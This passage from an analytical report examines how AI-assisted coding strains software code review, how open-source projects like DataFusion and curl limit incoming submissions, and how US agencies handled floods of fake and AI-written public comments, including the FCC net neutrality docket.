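The pattern is consistent with a bottleneck in review, but it could have other causes. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, and a team that publishes a release every month will not release more often just because it has more code to include. Some of the additional software may also be unwanted. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of four large online marketplaces, with little change in the fourth, but people's total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that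 translate to final outputs?* that the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of the human bottlenecks, but better AI will help less with a shortage of users.

Chen and Stratton simulated output up to 2031. Woodruff reports that in their simulation, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Such forecasts depend heavily on their models, but an executive who sees those two figures will want faster reviews, and the easiest way to get them is to approve more changes without reading them.

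### Lighter review in open-source projects

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after AI agents began contributing there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so the change seems to be part of a wider trend.

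This weakens any claim that rests on a before-and-after comparison, including the one from He and colleagues' company, but it does not rule out AI as a cause. A repository where no agent opens pull requests can still contain a lot of code that people wrote with an AI assistant, and its reviewers may be hurrying because of work elsewhere. The comparison with such repositories measures the effect of having agents in a particular repository, which is narrower than the effect of AI on software development. Substantive review at He and colleagues' company also fell steeply while the load on each reviewer was doubling.

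The only large effect Awan could attribute to agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Testing also improved a little.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines who reviews pull requests written by AI agents. Of 33,596 such pull requests in popular open-source repositories, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

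The same projects gave people's work about as little human review as agents' work. In repositories with both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of all pull requests by agents and 30.8% of all those by people. These percentages understate human attention because the researchers counted a silent approval as no review. The nearest equivalent at He and colleagues' company is therefore the share with a substantive review, 21%, not the 68% that had any human review.

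When an agent wrote the change, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2% when a person wrote it. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully, or may just be passing along an error message. A company that counts every human comment as a sign of substantive review will therefore overestimate how much its people are evaluating the code, and the overestimate will grow as agents write more of it. Duma and colleagues' category of direct human review has a similar weakness, since it includes remarks as brief as "lgtm" (looks good to me).

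### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers whether they think they are doing a good job, which records of comments and approvals cannot show. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then ran a survey with 2,590 respondents.

Many respondents said they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted. For 47%, this had become more common since AI-assisted coding began, and for 19% less common, while 35% said it now happened at least half the time. Pressure to review faster had grown for 42% and eased for 13%. One interviewee said that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Of the respondents, 56% found reviewing more mentally draining than before.

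Larger changes and authors who could not explain their work were among the most widely reported problems. More respondents said that descriptions lacking the necessary context had become rarer (47%) than more common (20%), which fits Awan's finding that descriptions have grown. Yet 42% spent more time than before working out poorly explained changes, while 25% spent less. This is what one would expect if, as Rahman and colleagues suggest, a clear description no longer shows that the author understands the change.

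Interviewees were more negative than survey respondents. Several complained that authors repeated the same mistakes or ignored comments, while survey respondents on balance said both had become less common. The researchers suggest that people with heavy review loads may encounter these problems more often. If so, a company's average could look good while the few people it depends on most are struggling.

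The researchers tested four measures of how much respondents used or encountered AI review, and none was linked to less difficulty in keeping up with reviews. People who used AI for their own reviews reported slightly more difficulty, probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help. One interviewee had built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so there was almost no comparison group.

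Of the respondents asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Reviewers can still fall further behind if the number of changes grows faster than the time saved on each. And 46% worried at least half the time that they had reviewed too little themselves after relying on AI.

The survey also asked which remedies, other than AI review, had helped most. Respondents picked up to two from those they had used or seen in use:

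| Strategy | Had used or seen it | In their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| More context on what the author intended | 36% | 26% |
| Written documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| Blocking changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
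| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

The top two strategies both require more of the author. But a strategy that few people had seen could not score highly. Comparing the columns shows that about five in six of those who had seen training or knowledge-sharing sessions put them in their top two, compared with about one in three for more people or hours. This comparison is rough because people who had seen only a few strategies had fewer to choose from. These figures measure what reviewers liked, and Newman and colleagues state that none of them shows a strategy leading to better reviews.

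### How review can slow down and thin out together

At the company studied by He and colleagues, review became both thinner and slower. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. They also received about 9% more human comments, though no more rounds of revision. So the people who did review AI-written changes engaged with them at some length, much as Chen and Stratton found elsewhere. The differences may partly reflect harder tasks, but they suggest that reviewers had not stopped caring.

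In 2025, as the volume of changes outgrew the reviewers, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took longer and longer, reaching a peak of about 66 hours or more from first commit to merge. That figure came down in early 2026, when the company was sending a smaller share of its changes through substantive review. Changes that did get a substantive review still took longer than before the surge. The slowest tenth of them had taken at least 63 hours before the surge and about 114 or more at the peak, and still took at least 73 in 2026.

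Companies with different policies might not follow the same path. This company's target counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for reviewing. It let changes merge without human review, and late in the period it began sending some through AI review and auto-approval. Where a firm requires human approval for every merge, coverage cannot fall, so overload has to show up as delays or approvals without comment. Many firms seem not to have settled on a review policy. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written. Only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The survey also found that 45% consider review capacity their biggest bottleneck, but that figure deserves some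 caution because the survey's sponsor sells AI review.

The samples differ too. He et al. describe their company as an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited tools and many new repositories, and its volume of changes tripled. Pull requests in the Jellyfish firms rose by about a third on average. Many teams can absorb a third more changes by shifting people's time, but hardly any could absorb three times as many. An average over 655 firms can also include some where changes got much less review, as long as enough others slowed down.

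Chen and Stratton's main evidence is time to approval and comments per change, and both can rise while the share of changes that get reviewed falls. A change that merges without approval has no time to approval, so that measure excludes it. Average comments per change can rise because a minority of changes receive many more. This seems to have happened at the company He and colleagues studied. By their regression estimate, a developer's changes received at least 40% more human comments on average after the target was announced, even though the share with any substantive review fell by almost half. That increase is close to the 38.6% in the Jellyfish data. Some of it may be instructions to AI agents of the kind Duma and colleagues counted.

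The most likely interpretation is that reviews slow down first, and that review coverage falls later if volume keeps growing and the company allows it. The evidence for this sequence is weak because it comes from one company's history. Data on review coverage at each of Chen and Stratton's firms would help test it, and the sequence would have more support if the firms with the largest increases in volume also had the largest falls in coverage.

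### How a manager can tell which is happening

Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes a company where the median time to first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to more than 16 in May 2026, while pull requests grew to about two and a half times their old size. Reviews there had clearly slowed down, but waiting times alone can't show whether they had also become less thorough, because reviewers can take a long time to get to a change and still check it carelessly.

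These signs separate the two more reliably when a manager reads them together:

| Sign | Review is slowing | Review is thinning |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first human review | Rises | Level, or falls after an earlier rise |
| Review coverage | Steady | Falls |
| Share of changes with a substantive review | Steady | Falls |
| Silent approvals per reviewer | Little change | Rise |
| Review hours per change | Steady or rising | Fall |
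| Time to merge for changes with a substantive review | Rises with the overall time | Stays high while the overall time falls |

A team can show signs from both columns, as the company that He and colleagues studied did. The last row takes a little more work because someone has to split the changes by the kind of review they received, but it is the best way to avoid mistaking bypassed review for a recovery. Woodruff points out that time to approval falls when reviewers have better tools and smaller changes, but also when a company merely raises its limit for auto-approval. If waiting times improve without more reviewers, smaller changes or fewer changes, coverage is the next thing to check.

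The count of substantive reviews should exclude instructions to agents. It should also exclude bot comments, which made up about half of all comments at the company studied by He and colleagues. The busiest reviewers should be examined separately, since Newman and colleagues' interviews suggest that they run into problems first.

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer review.

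## Limiting what reaches the reviewers

Anyone who can refuse work can reduce the load before review starts by accepting fewer, smaller or better-prepared proposals. Agencies mostly lack this option because they have to consider the comments they receive. Companies have it but seem to use it sparingly. At the large company that Newman and colleagues surveyed, only 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks oversized changes. Most experiments with such limits come from open-source projects, where strangers can submit unrequested work.

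### Three open pull requests per person

Apache DataFusion is an open-source engine for running database queries. Andrew Lamb, one of the maintainers who review and merge its changes, described the project's year in two posts, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (October 2026) and *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (December 2026). The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. From June to October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

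Lamb used to think he owed every author a proper review. Writing a pull request took effort, so he saw it as a sign of commitment and tried to match it. He even put newcomers first, because the project needed people who could write code. By October the project had far more code than it could review. Longtime contributors were waiting weeks for him, and he often got what looked like unedited AI replies to his comments within minutes. Lamb can prompt an AI system himself, so prompting one through another person only added work.

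The project now limits anyone without write access (permission to change the repository directly) to three open pull requests, not counting drafts, which authors mark as unfinished. Maintainers turn away fully autonomous agents. A script picks out prolific authors who probably put little effort into each change, and maintainers close their pull requests much sooner if those authors don't answer questions. Lamb now favours people who use the software, people who have contributed before, changes that another contributor has approved, and accounts more than a year old.

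DataFusion used to run automated tests for every contributor on shared machines, and on some autumn days the tests took more than seven hours to start. Moving most of that work to the contributors' own GitHub allowances cut the delay back to minutes. But the number of open pull requests was still climbing on 1 December, and Lamb does not expect that to change. It might have climbed faster without the limit, though he gives no figures for waiting times or for how many changes the maintainers closed.

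A limit per person can't cap the whole queue. Just 167 people with three pull requests each would fill a queue of 500, and new authors were arriving quickly. The limit also lets each person submit more as maintainers get faster. By Little's law, someone who always has three pull requests open submits 3 ÷ W a week, where W is the number of weeks each one stays open. If W is three weeks, that is one a week. If maintainers close bad submissions within a day, the same person can send 21 a week. So a project that closes pull requests quickly also needs a way to recognise repeat senders, as DataFusion's script does.

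GitHub (2026) made this kind of limit a standard setting in June. MapServer, a project for publishing maps online, adopted it in July, when Rouault (2026), in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*, told the other developers that he was unwilling to review pull requests from agents. He chose a limit of three open pull requests, and a colleague in the thread agreed, adding "your guess is as good as mine". GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers who like the setting, including one at AutoGPT who wants to review pull requests again. These quotations are weak evidence because GitHub selected them, but GitHub also acknowledges that a limit in one repository does not stop an account from spreading its pull requests over hundreds of repositories.

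### Closing the door to strangers

A stricter rule limits who may submit. *The Final Bottleneck* argues that when work arrives faster than people can finish it, they can keep going only by slowing its arrival or dropping some of it. As an example of what happens otherwise, it cites OpenClaw, an AI agent project with more than 2,500 open pull requests. Pi, another project it describes, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers do not yet trust.

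Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, built *Vouch* to manage that kind of trust. A maintainer vouches for someone by writing a short comment, which adds the person to a list. The software can close pull requests from everyone else. Maintainers can also denounce people, which blocks them. Projects can read each other's lists, so a contributor trusted by one project doesn't have to earn that trust again in another.

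Vouching can limit the total number of submissions, which a limit of three per person cannot, because maintainers decide how many people are on the list. But maintainers must also judge people before seeing much of their work. Someone they vouch for can still start using an agent for everything the next day, and a shared list can spread unfair denouncements as easily as deserved ones. Hashimoto calls the system experimental and lets each project set its own criteria for vouching.

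### What happened after curl stopped paying for bug reports

curl is a tool and code library for transferring data, and its developers put the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. From 2019 it paid a bounty to people who reported security vulnerabilities. These reports are not pull requests, but someone has to check every one. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on 31 January. By Stenberg's count the bounty had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. But the share of reports that turned out to be real had fallen from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025, and much of the rest was AI-written nonsense.

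Reports dropped in February. In a message to curl's mailing list on 12 February, Stenberg said it was too early to tell why, because curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. Curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without a bounty. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the nonsense had stopped, 15 to 16% of reports were real again, and they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

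Stenberg attributes the better quality to a change in tooling rather than to the end of the bounty. When someone on social media asked what curl had changed, he answered "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The bounty doesn't fully explain the flood of 2025 either, since projects such as Ruby and Rails also paid for reports and saw no meaningful rise.

The better reports made more work. In 2025, fewer than 5 in every 100 reports described real vulnerabilities. At the April rate, 200 reports would arrive in the time that 100 took in 2025, and about 31 would describe real vulnerabilities, each needing a fix and a public advisory. Roughly another 86 would be ordinary bugs, based on the 43% average for 2026 that Stenberg gives in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. *The pressure* describes more than one report a day by May, with Stenberg spending nearly all his working time on them. Rules that screen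 out bad proposals help little once most submissions are worth reading.

The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July, a pause its maintainers called the "summer of bliss". In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reports that they felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing neglected pull requests. He knew of no harm to users but said it was too soon to be sure. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had come on 1 July, nobody would have opened it for a month.

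curl kept receiving large numbers of reports. *Scrutinize our assessments* explains that since 26 October the project has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Attackers can read these reports too, but Stenberg accepts that risk for minor flaws. The project has also made its criteria for calling something a vulnerability stricter. It once considered charging a fee per report, but decided that refunds and international payments would create extra work and that a fee would deter some people with real findings.

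### Asking more of the author

Other rules let anyone submit but call for more preparation. Apache DataFusion recommends splitting changes of 500 lines or more. Icechunk, a data-storage project, asks people to discuss a large AI-assisted change before making it and reserves the right to close one that is too big to review meaningfully.

Splitting a change adds to the total review time, so a size cap saves time only if authors write less code. Lamb describes a change that began with more than 1,200 lines of code and tests, which would take over four hours to review by the earlier planning figures. After he pushed for something easier to check, he merged a version with 191 lines, which would take 46 minutes. The extra rounds of comments used up some of the time saved.

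Required tests are easy to enforce. One AI policy in the Apache Software Foundation's code repository requires contributors to run the relevant checks themselves, look at the results and show evidence. But agents can write tests too, so many projects also require authors to read and explain their own changes. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to read all generated code before asking anyone else to read it, and to be able to answer questions about it. The *AI contribution policy* of Autoware, a self-driving software project, treats a request for review as a claim that the author has read the change, understands it and believes it is correct.

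Reviewers seem to want much the same. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 practitioners what they require before starting on an AI-written pull request. Two-thirds (66.5%) want the automated tests to pass first, 56.9% want a clear description and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19.2% apply the same criteria whoever or whatever wrote it. Respondents also chose their reasons for postponing or skipping a review:

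| Reason to postpone or skip | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| Very large, with no clear division into parts | 51.0% |
| Changes behaviour but has no tests | 51.0% |
| Unfamiliar code with no context or reasons | 46.4% |
| Failing checks that the author has not tried to fix | 39.7% |
| Author has not answered earlier comments | 33.9% |

If a person submitted a change that claimed to reorganise code without altering what it does, and its tests passed, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept it without further explanation. For an AI-generated change, 19.7% would. The researchers acknowledge that the wording and order of the questions may explain part of that gap.

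They call the missing preparation "reviewability debt". A pull request can look complete even though nobody has established why it is needed, whether it works beyond the tests, or who will look after it. The reviewer then has to do that work or send the change back, so even a correct change can be a bad one to receive. One respondent called it unfair and unsustainable when a submission saves its author ten minutes but adds an hour of work for the reviewer. The survey records what people say they do and doesn't measure how many hours any of these rules would save.

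It also found that, when judging newcomers, 82.4% of respondents gave a lot of weight to a professional response to initial feedback, and only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile. This makes screening difficult, because a reviewer can find out how someone responds only by reviewing their work, whereas checking the age of an account takes seconds. A busy maintainer might reason that someone with an established account is less likely to waste their time, and Lamb's preference for older accounts relies on similar reasoning. Asking for an explanation before reviewing, which 55.6% of respondents favoured for suspect submissions, is a compromise, although an AI system can write the explanation too.

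### What the limits cost

Newcomers lose the most when projects limit what reaches reviewers. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but accounted for only 1.7% of commits. A project that shut them all out would lose little code at first, but it would have fewer people to choose its next maintainers from. Lamb concedes that newcomers can't build a record if nobody reviews their work, and replies that motivated ones will find a way. He may be right, but he is badly placed to know, because he is unlikely to hear from those who gave up. Rahman and colleagues suggest a fairer approach, in which maintainers say what is missing and reopen the pull request once the author supplies it.

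Limits also turn away useful fixes. The maintainers' best answer is that useful fixes also get lost in an overloaded queue. *The Final Bottleneck* points out that many pull requests become impossible to merge after waiting too long, because the surrounding code has changed. Lamb adds that minor changes from strangers take time away from larger projects that users need more. Both points are persuasive for routine fixes but less so for rare, serious ones, as curl's September report shows.

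Reviewers can miss the combined effect of small changes. At DataFusion, different authors submitted patches to one part of the query planner, each adding a special case for a new query. Each patch led to further bugs that produced wrong results, so maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began designing a general solution. A size cap encourages such piecemeal work, and with a limit of three, reviewers may see only part of a ten-part change at once. DataFusion therefore lets the author open one large draft, exempt from the limit, that shows how the pieces fit together.

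Disclosure rules work only if contributors are honest. Fedora, a Linux distribution, requires contributors to disclose when a significant part of their work comes from an AI tool (Brooks, 2025, *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*). Nobody can reliably check this, and contributors have a reason not to disclose, since 13.4% of the practitioners surveyed now review AI-written changes last. Autoware warns that undisclosed use, if discovered, undermines trust in all of a person's contributions. That may deter regular contributors, but someone using a new account has little trust to lose. OpenInfra, which supports open-source infrastructure software, bases its rule on accountability instead, and refuses autonomous submissions when no identifiable person will take responsibility for them. Limits on the number of changes, their size and failing tests don't depend on honesty about AI use.

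### Checking a limit, and what it turned away

A shorter queue is poor evidence that a limit works, because closing everything would shorten it too. If a limit works, regular contributors should wait less after it starts, and a larger share of merged changes should get a substantive review. Introducing one rule at a time makes it easier to tell which rule had an effect. curl ended its bounty and changed platforms at the same time, so its maintainers could not tell which had reduced the reports in February.

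The project should also review a random sample of the pull requests it refused. Suppose it closes 600 in three months without reviewing them. At 28 minutes each, reviewing them all would take 280 hours, while reviewing a random 60 would take 28. Ideally, the reviewers wouldn't know which pull requests the project had turned away. If they would have merged three of the 60, the best estimate is that the project lost 30 useful changes, but with so small a sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 83.

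At 30, reading everything would have taken more than nine hours for each useful change. If the project merges half of what it normally reviews, it spends about 56 minutes of review on each useful change, so the limit seems worthwhile. But one of the three might fix a serious security hole, and then finding out why the rule excluded it would matter much more than the average.

Maintainers can't sample work that people never submitted, but they can ask contributors who reached the limit what they held back, and look through their drafts. Whenever someone fixes a serious fault, maintainers can also search the closed pull requests for an earlier fix that nobody read.

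## What agencies learned from floods of public comments

US agencies can't limit each person to three comments or shut out strangers, and they receive far more comments than before. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments on proposed rules published on regulations.gov, a website that more than 200 agencies use. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. The growth came from a small number of dockets that drew enormous responses, not from an increase in the number of dockets.

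Most rules get little attention. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, picked ten proposed tax rules at random for *Tax Regulations* (2026). Five had drawn 11 comments or fewer, and one had drawn 11,050. An office can go years without a flood of comments, so it may have no routine for handling one.

### Nearly 18 million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. Letitia James, the New York Attorney General, announced in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports where they came from:

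| Who sent them | Fake comments | Position on repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies working for Broadband for America, an industry group | More than 8.5 million | For |
| One 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against |
| A source the investigators could not identify | More than 1.6 million | Against |

The industry's campaign got most of the headlines, but slightly more than half of the fakes opposed the industry.

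Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The work passed through a chain of contractors to lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details, which were supposed to find people who agreed to have a comment sent in their name. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes one small advertising company that claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people, none of whom had agreed. The company had copied about 1.4 million names from stolen records posted online and took most of the rest from an earlier comment campaign. Investigators found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three other lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million.

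Some of the trouble was already visible in 2017. *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017) found that only 6% of the 21.7 million comments submitted online were unique. Seven texts made up 38% of the total, and 475,482 comments arrived in the same second on 19 July. Almost 17,000 comments were submitted under the name "Net Neutrality", and more than 8 million used disposable email addresses. The FCC's form was supposed to verify email addresses, but the researchers could confirm that it had done so for only 3% of comments.

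These signs are better evidence of copying and automation than of fraud. Most of the comments in that burst used text from a website where supporters of net neutrality could sign a form letter. An organisation that collected real signatures and uploaded them together could produce the same burst. A comment sent under a stolen identity has a real name and address and may look normal. Investigators needed access to the companies' internal documents to work out who had agreed to what.

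On 24 May the FCC received 86,237 comments in one second, no two of them identical. One praised a policy that had "functioned supremely well for decades", and another said it had "functioned fabulously smoothly for decades". Software had apparently swapped synonyms into a template. The wording was clumsy, but a search for exact copies would already have missed these comments.

### What the FCC did with them

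The FCC voted for repeal in December 2017. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, defended how the agency handled the docket in a letter to a congressman (FCC, 2018). Pai wrote that the agency does not decide by tallying comments or give a comment more weight because of who sent it. For that reason, he said, it had never checked commenters' identities, and doing so would burden them and cost a great deal. The final order discussed the comments over nearly 200 pages and, according to Pai, did not rely on any that merely stated support or opposition.

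If that is accurate, the fake comments had little chance of influencing the decision directly. Pai had an obvious interest in saying so, but his account fits how agencies are supposed to work.

Next TV's *Title II Fans Claim Identity Theft* reports that more than a dozen people asked the FCC to remove false comments filed in their names. The FCC instead invited people who complained to file a statement in the same docket.

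Leaving identities unchecked is a problem when commenters make first-hand claims. If 3,000 people who say they are patients write that a new form takes them two hours to complete, an agency should want to know whether they are patients.

### When software words every comment differently

In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model that was primitive by current standards to write comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in Idaho. Weiss submitted 1,001 of them to the federal government's website, more than half of all the comments received, and later withdrew them. People who tried to tell the generated comments from human ones did no better than chance.

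Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that investigators had caught the fake net neutrality comments because they were relatively crude, and that AI would remove that weakness. It is hard to tell how far this has happened, because better fakes are less likely to be found.

The best-documented case of AI-written comments in a real rulemaking is a rule on transactions in digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Treasury proposed in August 2023. Regulations.gov now lists 44,821 comments on it. Some commenters wrote that they had used AI. Others complained that people were spamming the agency with AI-written comments, which would make their own concerns harder to hear. IRS officials told GAO that AI produces a different comment for each person even when everyone is making the same point. A second tax rule,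 on clean hydrogen, drew 29,989 comments after interest groups gave their members templates, which, unlike AI, produce recognisable copies.

The IRS has no way to tell how many of the 44,821 comments AI wrote, and it may not need one. Officials told GAO that they must consider every unique comment whether or not AI generated it, and someone who asks an AI system to word a sincere objection is doing much the same as someone who signs a form letter. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) treats the three kinds of comment in its title as separate problems. It also raises a legal question about comments that software both writes and submits, since the law gives "interested persons" the right to comment.

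GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for mass comments, including AI-written ones. Treasury refused, saying its existing guidelines reflect long experience and are deliberately flexible. GAO answered that the IRS manual has no specific guidance on such comments. The IRS has software that finds near-duplicates, but officials had used it for only about five proposed rules and sometimes found manual review quicker. GAO has the stronger argument, though a policy that depends on spotting AI-written text would fail. The IRS needs a plan for thousands of differently worded comments that make the same few points.

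### One comment that counted as 999,999

A docket's total can also be wrong even when none of the comments are fake. In 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would let political appointees decide which research the government funds. Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments* gives a total of more than 98,900 comments on 9 July. When the comment period closed four days later, McKenzie (2026) reported 496,769. By October OMB had posted 164,654 comments.

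Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad explained the gap in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026). Anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov could tick a box to say the file contained comments from more than one person or organisation. The form then asked how many, and the website added whatever number the person typed to the docket's total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on 16 July on a Bureau of Land Management docket that showed 310 comments. They submitted one comment with an attachment and entered 999,999, the highest number allowed. The next day the docket showed more than a million comments received, of which the agency had posted 301.

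Reporters had little chance of knowing this, because the explanation was several clicks away on a help page. Marcum and Haddad had learned of it only because someone told them.

Marcum and Haddad later compared archived copies of the website's code to work out when the flaw disappeared. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026), they found that the General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September. On 10 September the agency relabelled the total to make clear that it includes unpublished submissions. The agency did not correct old dockets, so the grant rule still shows 496,606 comments received and the test docket still shows more than a million.

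Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules from before the fix. For most, the number of comments received was close to the number posted. One exception was a maintenance order for a single aircraft model, with 656,575 comments received and four posted. They could not prove that someone had inflated the number received, but could think of no other explanation.

A large gap can have an innocent explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often posts one letter to represent thousands of copies. That probably explains most of the gap on its recent water rule, for which it received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095. The question on the form also had an honest use, because an organisation could upload its members' comments in a single file. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord replied to the July post that he had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020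 that claimed to contain more than 99 comments, and had found inflated numbers only from groups he did not consider legitimate. He would let organisations keep uploading in bulk if they gave a tax ID number, because without bulk uploads they will send their supporters to the website one by one and make more work for officials.

So 164,654 is the best count of submissions on the grant rule, but more people may have taken part. Early corrections can also be wrong. In July, Marcum and Haddad thought the true total was probably close to the roughly 50,000 comments already posted, but that turned out to be less than a third of it.

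### Whether numbers count, and whether they should

Officials say they don't count comments as votes. Stuart Shapiro, a former OMB official who has studied public comments, told Stat News (*Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative*, 2026) that no administration would let the number of comments affect its final decision. Marcum and Paine, who used to read comments for the government, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

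Steven Balla and colleagues studied more than a thousand mass comment campaigns at the EPA and found that the agency was generally less responsive to them than to detailed technical comments. This can be fair, because a form letter usually gives an agency less to answer. Some of the difference could also come from the size of the request, since campaigns tend to ask for big changes, such as dropping a rule, while a technical comment may ask for a different deadline.

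The dispute over whether the number of comments should matter intensified in 2021, when ACUS was drafting its advice on mass comments. According to Communications Daily's *Panel Delays Recommending Agencies Limit Some Comments*, the draft suggested that agencies might post one example of identical comments and invite organisers to submit a single comment with many signatures. More than 80 groups objected, and the committee postponed its vote. In a letter quoted by the advocacy group Free Press, the groups warned that agencies might treat genuine mass comments as a burden and display them in a way that hides how many people had commented. Free Press added that agencies must not treat comments from the public like the fraudulent ones in the net neutrality docket, and that mass comments matter most to communities shut out of other ways to influence policy.

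Randolph May, president of the Free State Foundation think tank, took the opposite side. May and the law professor Richard Pierce argued that the public wrongly sees rulemaking as a plebiscite, in which the number of comments for or against a rule measures public opinion and should sway the agency. May thought this mistake had caused the "comment war" over net neutrality, and wanted ACUS to study ways to curb mass computer-generated form comments.

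These views are largely compatible, because an agency can base its decision on the arguments and still report honestly how many people wrote in. ACUS took roughly this approach, with no position on whether totals should matter. The main disagreement is over whether to discourage mass comments. Discouraging them would save some work, but it would deter people who have no lobbyist and may not know what a substantive comment looks like.

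May and Pierce are right that comment totals are a poor measure of public opinion, even when every comment is real. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analysed about 51,000 comments on the grant rule and found that 94% opposed it. Only about 16% were form letters, so most of the opposition does not look orchestrated. But scientific societies had urged people to comment and built tools to help them, and people who don't follow research funding had little reason to write. OMB can conclude from the comments that many of the people most affected object strongly, though an opinion poll would measure public opinion much better.

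### False impressions, staff time and missed arguments

Floods of comments can mislead people about public opinion, use up staff time, and bury arguments that an agency needs to read. The evidence for these harms is very uneven.

The evidence is strongest that fake comments create false impressions. About four in five comments in the net neutrality docket were fake, and news outlets told readers that half a million people had commented on the grant rule. The industry's campaign also aimed to mislead people. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* quotes investigators who found an internal planning document saying that the comments would help provide "cover" for the repeal. A fake comment can help provide cover even if no official reads it. However, there is no good evidence that a false total has changed an agency's decision. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments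 in Agency Rulemaking* argues that the outrage over fakes was excessive and rested on a misunderstanding of notice and comment, though it agrees that agencies should try to keep fakes out.

IRS officials told GAO that mass campaigns and AI-written comments had added to their workload, but that they had enough staff at the time and neither of the two large dockets had substantially changed the timetable. GAO gives no figures for the hours involved. Reading 44,821 comments at two minutes each would take one person about 1,500 hours, or 37 weeks of full-time work, which a large agency can absorb. Reading 22 million would take one person about 30 years of full-time work, even at ten seconds each. An agency can handle a docket of that size only if software can recognise the copies, and AI makes copies harder to recognise.

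Missed arguments could do the most damage, but there is almost no evidence of how often volume causes agencies to miss them. The net neutrality repeal is a possible example. Santa Clara Law's *A Force for Net Neutrality* (2019) describes how a federal appeals court ordered the FCC in 2019 to reconsider the repeal's effects on public safety, twice citing comments by Catherine Sandoval, a law professor. The FCC had also failed to consider Lifeline, a programme that subsidises phone and internet service for people on low incomes, and access to utility poles, according to Benton Institute's *FCC's Net Neutrality Proceeding Too Narrow, Vague to Address Remand*.

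Nothing shows that the flood caused these omissions. FCC staff may have read Sandoval's comments and failed to address them properly. Outsiders usually learn that an agency overlooked an argument only when someone sues, so court cases can't show how often this happens.

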